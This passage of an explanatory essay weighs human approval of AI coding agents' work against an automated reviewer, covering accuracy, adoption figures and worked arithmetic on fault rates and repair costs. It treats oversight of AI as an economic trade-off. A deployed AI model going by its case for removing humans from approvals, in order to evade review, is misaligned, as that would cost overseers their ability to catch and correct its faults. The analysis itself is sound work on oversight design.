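All of these designs slow the work down or give the user something extra to do, except for the automated reviewer, which saves time by removing the user from most approvals. Keeping a human in charge may also reduce accuracy. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA, raises this possibility for doctors who supervise AI. A hospital might accept lower accuracy, but it should know how much lower.

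Companies that keep manual approval also have to worry about falling behind rivals. Anthropic, which sells the product, reports that business users who adopted the automated check complete about 25% more merged changes (pieces of code added to a shared project). The check may not be the cause, because these users chose to adopt it and may have been increasing their use of AI anyway. The figure also doesn't measure the size, value or faults of the changes.

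Repairing faults takes time, which reduces the advantage of working faster. Suppose a careful team makes 100 changes a week and a faster team makes 125. If 2% of the careful team's changes are faulty and each fault takes as long to repair as making five changes, the careful team is left with the equivalent of 90 changes. The faster team stays ahead until its fault rate reaches 5.6%. If each fault takes as long to repair as making 20 changes, the faster team loses its lead at 2.6%. So a company can sensibly drop most checks on its web pages, where faults are quick to repair, while keeping them on payments and customer records.

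Competition rewards a company for finding and fixing its mistakes only when the company itself bears the losses they cause. If a shop's refund rule underpays customers and they never notice, the shop spends no time fixing the rule and even saves a little money. A rival that spent a day finding and fixing the same rule would be a day behind.
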